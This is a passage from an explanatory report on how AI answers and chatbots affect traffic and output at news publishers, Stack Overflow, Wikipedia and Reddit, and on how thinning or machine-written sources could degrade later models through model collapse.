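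*Attention Allocation in Information-Rich Environments* (Dellarocas, Sutanto and colleagues, 2016) reports a series of experiments on a Swiss mobile news aggregator. The more information the aggregator gave about an article, the less likely readers were to open it. But when several articles on the same story competed, a longer extract and a photo made readers more likely to choose an article over the others. Each publisher therefore has a reason to allow longer extracts, even though publishers as a group may lose visits. Spain's compulsory fee prevented publishers from offering extracts for free to gain this advantage, but Google could still withdraw its news service.

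### The missing Associated Press stories

The Associated Press (AP) is an American news agency owned by newspapers and broadcasters. Google paid for a licence to host its stories in full on Google News. In December 2009, with the contract about to expire, Google stopped adding AP stories for about seven weeks. Yahoo News, the larger aggregator, kept carrying them.

Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, compared where Google News and Yahoo News users went next. After AP stories disappeared from Google News, 28% fewer people went on from there to a news site, relative to Yahoo News, a loss that Chiou and Tucker estimated at roughly 110 million visits a month. Visits to Google News itself did not fall noticeably compared with Yahoo News, so AP stories do not seem to have been the main reason people came.

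Of the older disputes, this one is the most similar to AI answers, because readers could get a complete, short account of the news without leaving Google. Yet those accounts seem to have sent people to other sites. In Chiou and Tucker's example, Google News displayed an AP story about the economic depression in Michigan with links to the Detroit News and the Lansing State Journal. After reading the summary, a reader could go to a local paper to learn more. The lost visits were mainly to local sites and to sites with a national reputation for quality.

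The study has two important limits. Its comparison of visits before and after the removal covers only a short period around the holidays, although Chiou and Tucker also looked at October 2010, when the AP stories were fully back. The study counts only visits that followed a visit to an aggregator, so it would not show whether the AP stories kept some people from going to a newspaper's site in the first place.

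Extra links don't always bring many extra visits. Calzada and Gil cite George and Hogendorn, who found that visits to local news sites rose by less than 1% when Google News added a strip of local headlines for American users in 2010.

### Answers on the results page before generative AI

Google answered some questions on its results page years before it introduced AI Overviews. A knowledge panel is a box of facts about a person, place or thing, often with text from Wikipedia. A featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from one website and places above the ordinary results. Either can give the searcher everything she wanted.

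*The Substantial Interdependence of Wikipedia and Google* (McMahon, Johnson and Hecht, 2017) reports two experiments that removed Wikipedia material from participants' Google results without their knowledge. People clicked on the results significantly less often when Wikipedia was missing, which the researchers took as a sign that Google had become a worse search engine. Wikipedia relied on Google for many of its readers, but the experiments also showed that placing its content directly on the results page, as Google's panels do, significantly reduced visits to Wikipedia.

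Google, for its part, depends heavily on Wikipedia. *A Deeper Investigation of the Importance of Wikipedia Links to Search Engine Results* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021) found links to Wikipedia on 67% to 84% of results pages for common and trending queries.

The evidence on featured snippets is weaker. In a 2017 study, the marketing firm Ahrefs found that a page quoted in a featured snippet received about 8.6% of clicks, while the top result received about 26% when there was no snippet. But Google tends to choose questions for snippets that a short passage can answer.

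CelebrityNetWorth, a website that publishes estimates of famous people's fortunes, lost far more traffic after Google began showing those estimates as featured snippets in 2016. Its founder, Brian Warner, told The Outline that traffic in January 2017 was 65% lower than a year earlier (Jeffries, 2017, *How Google Eats a Business Whole*). The figure is Warner's own and has no comparison group, but it is easy to believe that the snippets caused the drop, because someone who wants a single number has no reason to open the page once Google has displayed it.

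### What bargaining laws achieved and what they cost

Australia and Canada tried to make platforms pay for news regardless of how the platforms affected visits to news sites. Australia's News Media Bargaining Code of 2021 allows the government to designate a platform, which must then negotiate with publishers. If they cannot agree, an arbitrator chooses between the two sides' final offers. While parliament was considering the bill, Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week and mistakenly blocked the pages of some health and emergency services. It restored news after the government agreed to amend the bill.

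Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, then signed more than 30 deals with Australian publishers, and the government did not have to designate either company. Rod Sims, who led the competition regulator when it designed the code, estimated that the deals were worth more than A$200 million a year. But in 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew its deals. The threat of designation had led to a few years of payments to publishers but had not secured them a lasting income from Meta.

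The brief block also let researchers measure what Facebook gained from news. Song and Manchanda found that carrying news increased activity on posts unrelated to news, according to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business. The block was too short to show any long-term effect.

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, also required large platforms to negotiate with publishers. Google obtained an exemption by agreeing to pay C$100 million a year to Canadian news organisations. Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram from August 2023, and the block was still in place in summer 2026, according to *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026).

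The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Old News, New Reality* (2024) found that engagement (likes, comments and shares) with Canadian news outlets on Facebook and Instagram was 85% lower between 26 May and 19 June 2024 than on the same dates in 2023. Across all the major social media platforms, it was 43% lower. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 no longer posted on any platform. Lavigne and colleagues compared the six months before and after the block and found that engagement fell most in rural areas, by 89%, compared with 48% in large cities. Several owners of local newspapers were in financial trouble at the same time, so the block doesn't account for all of these losses.

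Engagement is also a poor measure of readership. Facebook engagement was bound to collapse once Canadians could no longer see the outlets' posts, and it doesn't show how many people visited the outlets' own websites. The evidence on those visits is mixed. Pixel Envy's *Meta Restricted News in Canada One Year Ago* (2024) cites a traffic ranking in which visits to the Toronto Star fell by 27.8% over a year while visits to the National Post rose by 20.4%. A small publisher that relied on Facebook could do much worse. Now Media Group, in British Columbia, told Darpan Magazine that it had lost 70% of its audience and half its revenue.

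Only 41% of Facebook users knew about the block. Among the Facebook and Instagram users who did, 45% told Lavigne and colleagues that they had started visiting news websites directly. Other users shared screenshots of articles. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) found that these drew as much engagement in political Facebook groups as links to news had before the block. A screenshot gives readers the article's words without a link to follow, so the block replaced some market expansion with pure substitution.

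Meta could refuse to pay because it expected to lose little by dropping news. Google has tested how much it would lose. *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025) describes an experiment in which Google removed 13,409 European news domains from search, Google News and its Discover feed for 1% of users in eight EU countries. After about eleven weeks, the number of people using search each day was 0.8% lower than in a control group. Search advertising revenue had not measurably changed, and the margin of error ruled out a fall of more than about half a percent. The Discover feed lost about 5% of its daily users and 2% of its revenue, but it earns only a small part of Google's income.

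Liu is an economist at Google, and the company wanted the result for its negotiations with publishers. Industry experts called the research "self serving", as Maher (2025) reports in *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts*. Coalfire, an outside firm, later confirmed that Google had run the test and done the calculations accurately, according to Liu's *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (2025).

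Even if its calculations are accurate, the test isn't a good guide to what would happen if Google dropped news altogether. It removed only European publishers, and the sites that gained the most clicks included Wikipedia and Infobae, a news site from Argentina. Google therefore still had other people's work to show in place of the missing articles. Eleven weeks is also a short time for people to change search engines, and no rival could advertise that it had news and Google didn't. The test does support a narrower conclusion, that news searches bring Google little advertising money directly. A 2023 white paper reached a very different figure, estimating that Google owed publishers $10 billion to $12 billion a year, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's news ban in Canada has led to a media disaster*.

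### Which lessons carry over to AI answers

The main finding from Spain, that aggregators increase visits overall, applies poorly to AI assistants. Readers who see a headline and an extract learn that an article exists, but most of it remains unread. In the town tax example, Google News might show "Council doubles tax on empty houses" and the first sentence of the article, and the woman would still have to open the article to find out whether she owes anything. An assistant that combines several sources can tell her, so she may have no reason to visit any of them. Agarwal and Sen draw the same contrast between the old disputes over links and snippets and the new one over synthesis. Their experiment found a large loss of clicks, whereas the old studies mostly found gains.

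Small outlets may lose the advantage that aggregators gave them. In Spain, small outlets gained the most from Google News because it introduced them to new readers. But among the chatbot users Padilla and colleagues studied, small websites lost the most. An assistant can use a small site's work without the reader noticing the site's name.

The German lesson applies much better to AI assistants. A publisher that withdrew alone lost visibility while its competitors kept theirs. A newspaper that keeps its articles out of AI answers runs a similar risk if the assistant can get the same facts elsewhere, and it may not regain the visits it hoped to protect. Its position is stronger if nobody else has the facts, as with those the reporter got by calling the tax assessor.

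The AP case is a reason not to assume that every complete summary reduces visits to its sources. Those summaries covered a national story and appeared beside links to local papers with more detail. An AI answer about a big news event might work the same way for some readers, but CelebrityNetWorth had nothing more to offer someone who only wanted to know a celebrity's net worth.

Google's European test is a poor guide to how much AI companies need news. It ended in January 2025, before Google introduced AI Overviews in countries such as Italy and Spain, and it measured the value of links to news. An assistant that lost access to news would have to answer questions about recent events, such as last night's council vote, from whatever else it could find.

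## Whether losing readers makes sources produce less

A source can lose readers and still produce as much. A newspaper might replace lost advertising revenue with subscriptions, and a Wikipedia editor may not know how many people read her article last month. On a question forum, though, readers and writers are often the same people. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of a forum, the forum loses both a visit and a question. Forums therefore provide the clearest evidence that AI answers can reduce what a source produces.

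### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow's database is public, so anyone can count the questions that programmers post there. An article on a German technology site, KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), gives these totals:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
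| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

Monthly question counts are rough. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* gives 1,442 for July 2026, while KIberblick's later query found 1,175. The database leaves out deleted questions, which could explain why a count shrinks, but not why the June count rose from 1,076 to 1,705. Errors of this size matter little when the total has fallen by more than 99%.

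The number of questions on Stack Overflow began falling well before ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, the site received about 2.2 million questions in 2016 and 1.3 million in 2022. Programmers had long complained that moderators closed questions too quickly and that regulars were rude to beginners. In one sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% ran into an obstacle such as closure, a lack of replies or unexplained downvotes.

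The earlier decline was much too slow to account for the later one. Between 2020 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 15% a year. At that rate, Stack Overflow would have received roughly 800,000 questions in 2025, but it received 108,981. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools in the site's own survey rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

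Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs estimated ChatGPT's early effect on Stack Overflow by comparing it with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics forums, where they expected ChatGPT to be a weaker substitute. Their first draft, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6%. The later published estimate was 25% within six months, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). The draft found no significant change in votes on posts, although the average vote should have improved if ChatGPT had mainly removed bad posts.

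Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that a comparison with other websites cannot rule out causes that affected only Stack Overflow. The site's disputes over moderation are an obvious possible cause. This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 25%, but such causes are a much less convincing explanation for the collapse that followed.

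Stack Overflow users posted fewer answers as well as fewer questions after ChatGPT's release. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) counted 543,533 answers in a period before the release and 425,391 in a period after it, a fall of 22%. The number of questions with an accepted answer (one the asker marked as the solution) fell by 26%. These before-and-after counts include any decline that was already under way.

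### Which questions disappeared

The loss would matter less if chatbots had taken over only questions that Stack Overflow had already answered many times. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, using questions from two years before ChatGPT's release to three years after it. They used a language model to sort 54,600 questions about Python programming by difficulty, and checked its ratings against those of four trained people.

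| Difficulty | Share of questions before ChatGPT | Share three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 7% |
| Intermediate | 53% | 35% |
| Advanced | about 15% | 54% |

The easy questions disappeared mainly from subjects that Stack Overflow already covered extensively, such as loops in Python. Rarer subjects made up a larger share of the remaining questions. After three years, the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend, and the most popular languages generally lost the most.

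Han and colleagues conclude that complex and less common knowledge persists, but this is true only of its share of the questions, not of their number. If 15% of the questions in November 2022 were advanced, Stack Overflow received about 16,000 advanced questions that month. In September 2026 it received 969 questions in total, so even if all of them were advanced, the number had fallen by about 94%. The 15% comes from Python alone, so the calculation is rough, but any plausible share would give a similar result.

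It isn't always a loss when a programmer doesn't post a question publicly, since she may have got a good answer from a chatbot without risking having her question closed as a duplicate. But a private chat leaves no public thread, and KIberblick points out that such threads also collected objections and warnings, such as a note that a solution stopped working in version 3 of some software.

In October 2026, Stack Overflow's head of community responded to predictions of the site's demise. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the response, which says that such predictions "confuse a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of the knowledge itself. This is a fair description of the archive, which holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, but the archive doesn't help a programmer whose problem involves software released last month.

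Easy questions also brought in newcomers who later answered hard ones. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. In the communities whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's launch, while the number of committed regulars barely changed. Such a forum can seem healthy for years because its regulars keep answering, then run short of experts as they leave.

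### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Most people who read Wikipedia never edit it, so losing one visit usually doesn't reduce the amount of new text. But losing readers could reduce it over time, because new editors start out as readers, and existing editors may lose interest if they think nobody reads their work.

In *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT*, Lyu, Siderius and colleagues (2025) compared Wikipedia articles that resembled what ChatGPT could produce with articles that did not. After ChatGPT's launch, editing and views fell more for the similar articles, but only among those that were both newly created and popular.

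Reading and editing weakened in the same places, as we would expect if losing readers leads to losing editors. But the same pattern would also appear if editors had stopped writing what ChatGPT could already explain, regardless of how many people were reading. Sending readers back to Wikipedia would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

Researchers at King's College London compared views of Wikipedia in 12 languages, six from places where people could use ChatGPT and six from places where they couldn't. *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown, but challenges remain warn researchers* (2025) reports that use didn't fall after ChatGPT's launch, but grew more slowly in the languages where it was available. The two groups may differ in other ways, such as how many people were getting internet access for the first time. The study measured reading, so it doesn't show whether anyone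 wrote less.

These findings fit with Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimate that AI Overviews reduced English Wikipedia's search visits by about 5%, revised from 15% in an earlier draft. Wikipedia is losing some readers, and some articles get less editing than they otherwise would, but there has been no collapse like Stack Overflow's. The fall in new registrations that The Signpost reported is concerning, though it began years before ChatGPT and total edits rose over the same period. If the problem is in recruiting new editors, it could take many years to show up in the articles.

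AI companies' demand for text also adds to Wikipedia's costs. According to King's College London, programs collecting text for AI training have increased traffic so much that Wikipedia's servers struggle to keep up. The money the Wikimedia Foundation spends on serving these programs can't go to helping editors.

### Why Reddit did not follow Stack Overflow

Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities by subject. Many of its users ask for practical help, so chatbots might have drawn people away from it too. Ibrahim and Zaki compared 26 communities that give factual help, on subjects such as law, personal finance and broken computers, with 90 communities for hobbies such as knitting and houseplants. They counted posts in the six months after ChatGPT's release and in the same months a year earlier.

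The help communities received 5.1% more posts relative to the hobby communities. The margin of error runs from about 3% fewer to 14% more, which rules out the 8.3% decline that an earlier study reported for Reddit's advice communities.

Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, which changed how they interpreted one result. In communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, posts fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18% a year for at least five years, so the fall after the release doesn't show that ChatGPT caused it.

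Six months is early, since many people had not yet tried a chatbot. In a longer comparison that ends in November 2025, posts in the help communities rose by 24% relative to the hobby communities. Google had signed a licensing deal with Reddit and introduced AI Overviews by then, so Ibrahim and Zaki don't credit ChatGPT with the rise. The rise still makes a large hidden decline unlikely. They also tested whether machine-written posts were hiding a fall in human ones. The share of machine-written posts rose only two or three percentage points more in the help communities, probably too little to hide even the 8.3% decline.

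Subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference between the two sites. Burtch, Lee and Chen found that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow but not in Reddit's communities for software developers. They attribute this to stronger social ties on Reddit, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026). Stack Overflow's rules discouraged chat and repeated questions, so many people came only for answers, which a chatbot could supply.

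### How AI Overviews may have increased commenting

Zhang and colleagues studied AI Overviews, which link to the pages they summarise, unlike a basic chatbot. Google lists Reddit's adult communities in its ordinary results but doesn't let AI Overviews cite them, so the researchers could compare 70,683 communities that Overviews may cite with 34,329 that they may not. They counted comments from January 2024 to July 2025 and used August 2024 as the starting date for Overviews, because Google brought them to six more countries that month.

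Daily comments in the citable communities rose by 12.0% relative to the others, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. Because the two increases are nearly equal, the extra comments came mostly from additional people rather than from regulars writing more. Small and medium-sized communities had the largest percentage gains.

This is the opposite of what happened at Stack Overflow. Zhang and colleagues explain it with the same two effects that news aggregators had, substitution and the discovery of new sources. They argue that which effect is stronger depends on what the reader wants. A reader who searches for the capital of France doesn't need to open a thread once she has the answer. But if she wants to know what it is like to live in Paris, she may read a two-sentence summary, see that it comes from people who live there, and open the thread to read their stories or ask a question.

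Zhang and colleagues tested this by having a language model sort the communities into those useful to someone who reads only the posts and those where most of the value lies in the discussion. Commenting rose in both groups, but the gain was 2.3 times as large in the discussion communities.

The gain faded after August 2025, when Google made AI Mode available worldwide and people could ask follow-up questions on Google itself. The extra benefit to discussion communities disappeared for comments and shrank by 59% for the number of commenters. By November 2025, the researchers could no longer detect any overall gain in the citable communities. They argue that AI Mode gave people some of what they used to get from the discussion. Growing trust in AI answers could have had a similar effect, but the gain held steady from April to July 2025 and fell only after AI Mode arrived.

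Adult communities are an imperfect comparison group. Many of them exist to share pictures, and they had less than a third as many comments to begin with. The averages also show where the result comes from:

| Average daily comments per community | Before August 2024 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citable communities | 105.4 | 114.5 | +9.2 |
| Adult communities | 32.3 | 28.8 | −3.4 |

More than a quarter of the estimated gain of 12.6 comments comes from the decline in the adult communities. If something unrelated to Google caused that decline, the gain is closer to 9% than 12%. The citable communities might also have grown for reasons that did not affect the adult ones, such as Reddit ranking higher in Google's ordinary results. Zhang and colleagues found no sudden jump in comments after Google's ranking update of March 2024, but their test covers only 30 days on either side and could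 miss a slow effect. In their sensitivity test, the result for comments holds only if the two groups drifted apart afterwards by no more than 30% of their largest earlier drift.

A gain for Reddit is also consistent with Agarwal and Sen's finding that websites as a whole lost clicks. If Overviews cite Reddit often, Reddit can receive a larger share of a smaller total, at the expense of sites that Overviews cite less.

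More comments don't necessarily mean more knowledge. On Reddit the answers are in the comments, so 12% more of them could include thousands of first-hand accounts and corrections, but they could also be jokes or people writing "same here". Zhang and colleagues counted comments without assessing their quality. They found no clear change in the number of new posts, so Overviews most likely brought more people into existing discussions without starting many new ones. Some of the new comments may also be machine-written. Ibrahim and Zaki found no sign that machine-written comments had built up faster in help communities than in hobby communities, but their detectors barely worked on comments from some models.

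### Job cuts and closures at publishers

When publishers lose visits, they earn less and so produce less. Several companies have cut jobs after losing search traffic, but AI is rarely the only cause.

Business Insider is the most often cited case. Its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and it then cut 21% of its staff, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. But ChatGPT didn't exist for the first seven months of that period, and Americans didn't get AI Overviews until May 2024, about two-thirds of the way through.

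Agarwal and Sen's experiment implies that Overviews reduce outside clicks by about 16%, which gives a rough idea of how much they could have contributed to the 55% fall in Business Insider's search traffic. If the site lost visits at that rate, other causes must have cut its search traffic by about 46%. Even if every search that used to lead to Business Insider had shown an Overview, and this had reduced its clicks by 38%, other causes would still have had to cut its traffic by about 27%. Chatbots may be one of those causes. Changes to Google's rankings and to the site's own output are others, and the published figures don't separate them.

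Other cases have the same difficulty. PPC Land reports that the publisher Bauer announced in April 2026 that it would close its German digital subsidiary, cutting 160 jobs. Bauer named clicks lost to AI Overviews as one of three pressures. The UCLA Anderson Review also mentions Vox Media, which began selling parts of its business in May 2026 after a steep loss of search traffic. At The New York Times, search supplied 36.5% of traffic in April 2025, compared with almost 44% three years earlier. That share could have fallen simply because more readers came by other routes.

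Overviews are relatively rare on news searches, so news sites have probably lost less traffic to them than sites that explain things. But according to Seer Interactive, even on searches without an Overview, people clicked on ordinary results 41% less often than a year earlier. Nobody has established why, but Overviews didn't directly take those clicks.

At some small sites, the timing is more consistent with AI being the cause. The travel blog The Planet D lost half its traffic in 2024, shortly after AI Overviews appeared. Bloomberg found that at least three of the businesses Google invited to an October 2024 meeting for website creators have since shut down. Overfishing.org, a reference site not run for profit, closed after 21 years, which PPC Land attributes to AI Overviews. Its closure suggests that people who earn nothing from their readers may still stop publishing when they lose those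 readers. These are individual cases without a comparison group, and people are more likely to hear about a blog that closed than about one that kept publishing.

None of these accounts includes a count of what the publishers stopped producing. A newsroom that loses a fifth of its staff will almost certainly publish less or check less. But it may first cut articles written to attract search traffic, such as lists of public holidays, which an assistant can replace without much loss. Losing the same number of jobs in court reporting would do far more damage to what the public can find out.

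### Which sources are most exposed

The risk to a source depends on what keeps it producing.

| Type of source | What it mainly depends on | How AI answers could reduce its output |
|---|---|---|
| News sites, blogs and how-to sites that live on advertising | Visits | Income falls, and the owner cuts staff or closes |
| Question forums | People who ask and answer | Questions go to chatbots, and fewer newcomers become experts |
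| Wikipedia | Volunteer editors and donors | Fewer readers go on to edit or give money |
| Official statistics and grant-funded science | Public budgets and grants | Little direct effect |

Some sources belong in more than one row. Reddit needs people to write and to see advertisements. Advertising brought in $549 million in a recent quarter, compared with $36 million from data licensing, according to PPC Land. A newspaper with many subscribers can survive a bad year for search traffic more easily than one that depends on advertising, though it still has to find new subscribers.

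Money can replace lost visits but not lost contributors. If an AI company paid a newspaper as much as it had lost in advertising, the newspaper could keep its reporters, but the same payment to a forum would not bring back the people who used to ask questions. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, note that forum volunteers contribute to build a reputation, to feel they belong and to return the help they have received. They warn that payments from AI companies could even drive volunteers away if they came to feel that others were profiting from their free work.

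A national statistics office is much less vulnerable to losing readers, because it publishes the unemployment rate on a fixed date with public money, however many people open the page. A scientist with a grant has the money before anyone reads the paper, and her career depends more on other scientists citing her work than on the public visiting it. Lost visits could still do some harm over time. An agency whose name nobody sees may find it harder to defend its budget, and a journal may lose subscriptions if libraries see fewer downloads. But these effects are indirect, and a government can decide to keep paying.

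A publicly funded statistics office would still calculate the unemployment rate next month even if every reader got it from an assistant. But public funding doesn't protect the people who explain or question what official sources publish. The local reporter who finds out which factory closed, or the worker who describes on a forum how she claimed her benefits, might stop if they lost their readers.

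## How weaker sources could make later AI models worse

When a reporter stops covering the local council, AI companies have fewer new articles to train on and assistants have fewer to retrieve. Both can lose good material even when reporters keep writing, if machine-written pages crowd out human ones or publishers block crawlers.

| What happens to the sources | Effect on training | Effect on grounding |
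|---|---|---|
| People publish less | Later models learn less about recent events and new subjects | The assistant finds nothing about last night's vote |
| Machine-written pages make up more of what remains | Models learn from earlier models' output, with its errors and gaps | Searches return pages that repeat one another |
| Publishers block AI crawlers | New models miss the blocked pages, though companies may hold old copies | The assistant can't read the article, if the publisher also blocks crawlers used for search |

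A single missing article mainly harms grounding. Losses harm training when they add up across a whole subject, as they might if programmers stopped discussing new software in public.

### How model collapse works

Most of the research concerns machine-written text in training data. Model collapse is a loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models, and chance alone can cause it.

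Suppose people have written 100 articles about taxes on empty houses, including two about inherited houses. A model learns the mix of subjects perfectly and writes 100 new articles, choosing each subject at random in the same proportions. A second model trains only on those new articles and writes 100 more, and so on.

The first model might write three articles about inherited houses, or one, or none. The chance of none is 0.98^100, or about 13%. More generally, a subject with a share *q* of the articles disappears from the next *M* articles with probability (1 − *q*)^*M*. Luck can also make a subject more common, but once it has disappeared, no later model can learn it. The table shows how often subjects disappear.

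| Subject | Human articles out of 100 | Gone after 1 round | Gone after 5 rounds | Gone after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary empty houses | 60 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Second homes | 30 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Houses under renovation | 8 | under 1% | about 7% | about 23% |
| Inherited houses | 2 | 13% | about 53% | about 70% |

Rare cases, which statisticians call the tails of a distribution, disappear first. If the process continues long enough, only one subject remains.

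Total collapse is very far off for a large dataset. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculate that the number of training rounds before this happens grows with the amount of data. With roughly a quadrillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public text, developers could train trillions of models first. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) also find that forgetting is slow when models learn simple distributions from many samples.

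A large dataset does much less to protect rare facts. If a fact appears in exactly one document, its chance of disappearing in the first round is about 37% whether the dataset holds 100 documents or 100 billion. A real model can increase the loss by learning its data imperfectly. Developers also often set models to favour likely words, which removes more unusual material, as Xie and Hu (2026) note in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*.

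### The 2024 experiment and the reply

Some of the first experiments used pictures. In *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023) trained nine generations of image models, each only on the previous model's pictures. On several image datasets, quality and variety declined with each generation.

The idea became widely known in July 2024, when *Nature* published *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, which included an experiment with text. The researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the 64 tokens that followed each block. This produced a machine-written dataset as large as the original, which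 they used to train the next generation of the model.

The researchers tested how well each generation predicted real Wikipedia text, using perplexity, a measure that is lower when a model predicts better. Perplexity fell from 115 to 34 when the first model trained on real articles, then rose in later generations. The writing also drifted off topic. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages.

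In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance declined only slightly. Even without the original articles, the decline was limited. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in a 2023 draft of the paper levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the experiment had the wrong set-up, because existing text stays on the internet after a model is trained. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, the error on test stories rose with every generation. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. Larger datasets don't explain the difference, since replacing the old stories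 with a larger number of new ones still made the models worse.

They also proved a version of this result for a much simpler model, one that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let *E* be the first model's error. After *n* rounds:

- if new data replace old data, the error is *nE*
- if new data join old data, the error is at most *E*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The second sum stays below about 1.65 however many rounds there are. In round ten, for example, the newest batch is a tenth of the data, so its mistakes have little effect on the fit. After ten rounds, the error is 10*E* with replacement and at most 1.55*E* with accumulation.

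In the tax example, accumulation means the two human articles about inherited houses never disappear. But after ten rounds they could be the only two among 1,100, so the subject could still become much rarer. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on photographs of faces. Even with accumulation, later models stopped producing details such as glasses.

The language experiment also provides little evidence about rare human knowledge, because its largest model had 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories.

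### What later studies add

Researchers have often disagreed because they meant different things by "collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled over five rounds and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising.

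Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic versions are unlikely, because developers keep human data and their filters are improving. They still expect models to lose some of the tails, and say that nobody knows how much or how quickly. This concession is notable because two of them also worked on the 2024 reply.

The most pessimistic result is a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they showed that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. The proof concerns simplified mathematical models. Real models have kept improving quickly while machine-written text has spread to far more than 0.1% of the web, so the result is a poor guide to their overall progress. It could still hold for particular kinds of knowledge that nobody has measured.

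Other work has narrowed the conditions for collapse. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that many studies have found that adding to the original data keeps errors bounded. But *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof by Barzilai and Shamir that this works only under certain mathematical conditions. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyzes networks of models that learn from one another. It finds that a model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing if that other model learns only from stable sources. It also finds that a model that takes data from an unstable source can collapse even if its other data are good.

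AI companies can therefore probably avoid total collapse by keeping the human text they already have. But that text doesn't cover a tax rule the council passed this year. For new facts, the companies depend on how much of what people now publish is reliable and open to crawlers.

### How much of the web is machine-written

The most careful estimate of how much of the web contains AI text comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl collected between 2019 and August 2026, ran software that detects AI writing, and corrected for the software's mistakes. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share had risen by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

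*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found a much lower figure of 10% in July 2026, although it also used Common Crawl and one of the same detectors. A likely explanation is that Pew didn't correct for AI text that the detector missed, and counted only pages with significant signs of AI writing. Language doesn't explain the difference, because Pew's sample was entirely in English, where Visokay and colleagues found more AI text than in other languages.

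Both figures include pages written long before ChatGPT. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on more than a third of pages published since its release. That share is a better guide to the sources of new information that later models will have.

AI-written text is spread unevenly across the web. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other important sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group, made up largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Developers who favour well-known sites will therefore take in less AI text, but small sites are also the most likely to contain facts that appear nowhere else. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 that found AI use in roughly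 9%, mostly at small local outlets.

None of these figures measures how much of the text is bad. If the reporter attends the council meeting, calls the assessor and then asks a chatbot to tidy her article, the article may count as AI text even though it contains facts that nobody else has. A site that uses AI to rewrite her article adds no new facts. For training, whether a page adds new facts matters more than whether a detector flags it.

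### How much of the web is closed to AI crawlers

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) documented an abrupt rise in restrictions on training data. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which restates the figures, robots.txt files restricted almost no text in major training collections in April 2023. A year later, they restricted more than 5% of all tokens and more than a quarter of tokens from the most actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, a widely used collection of web text.

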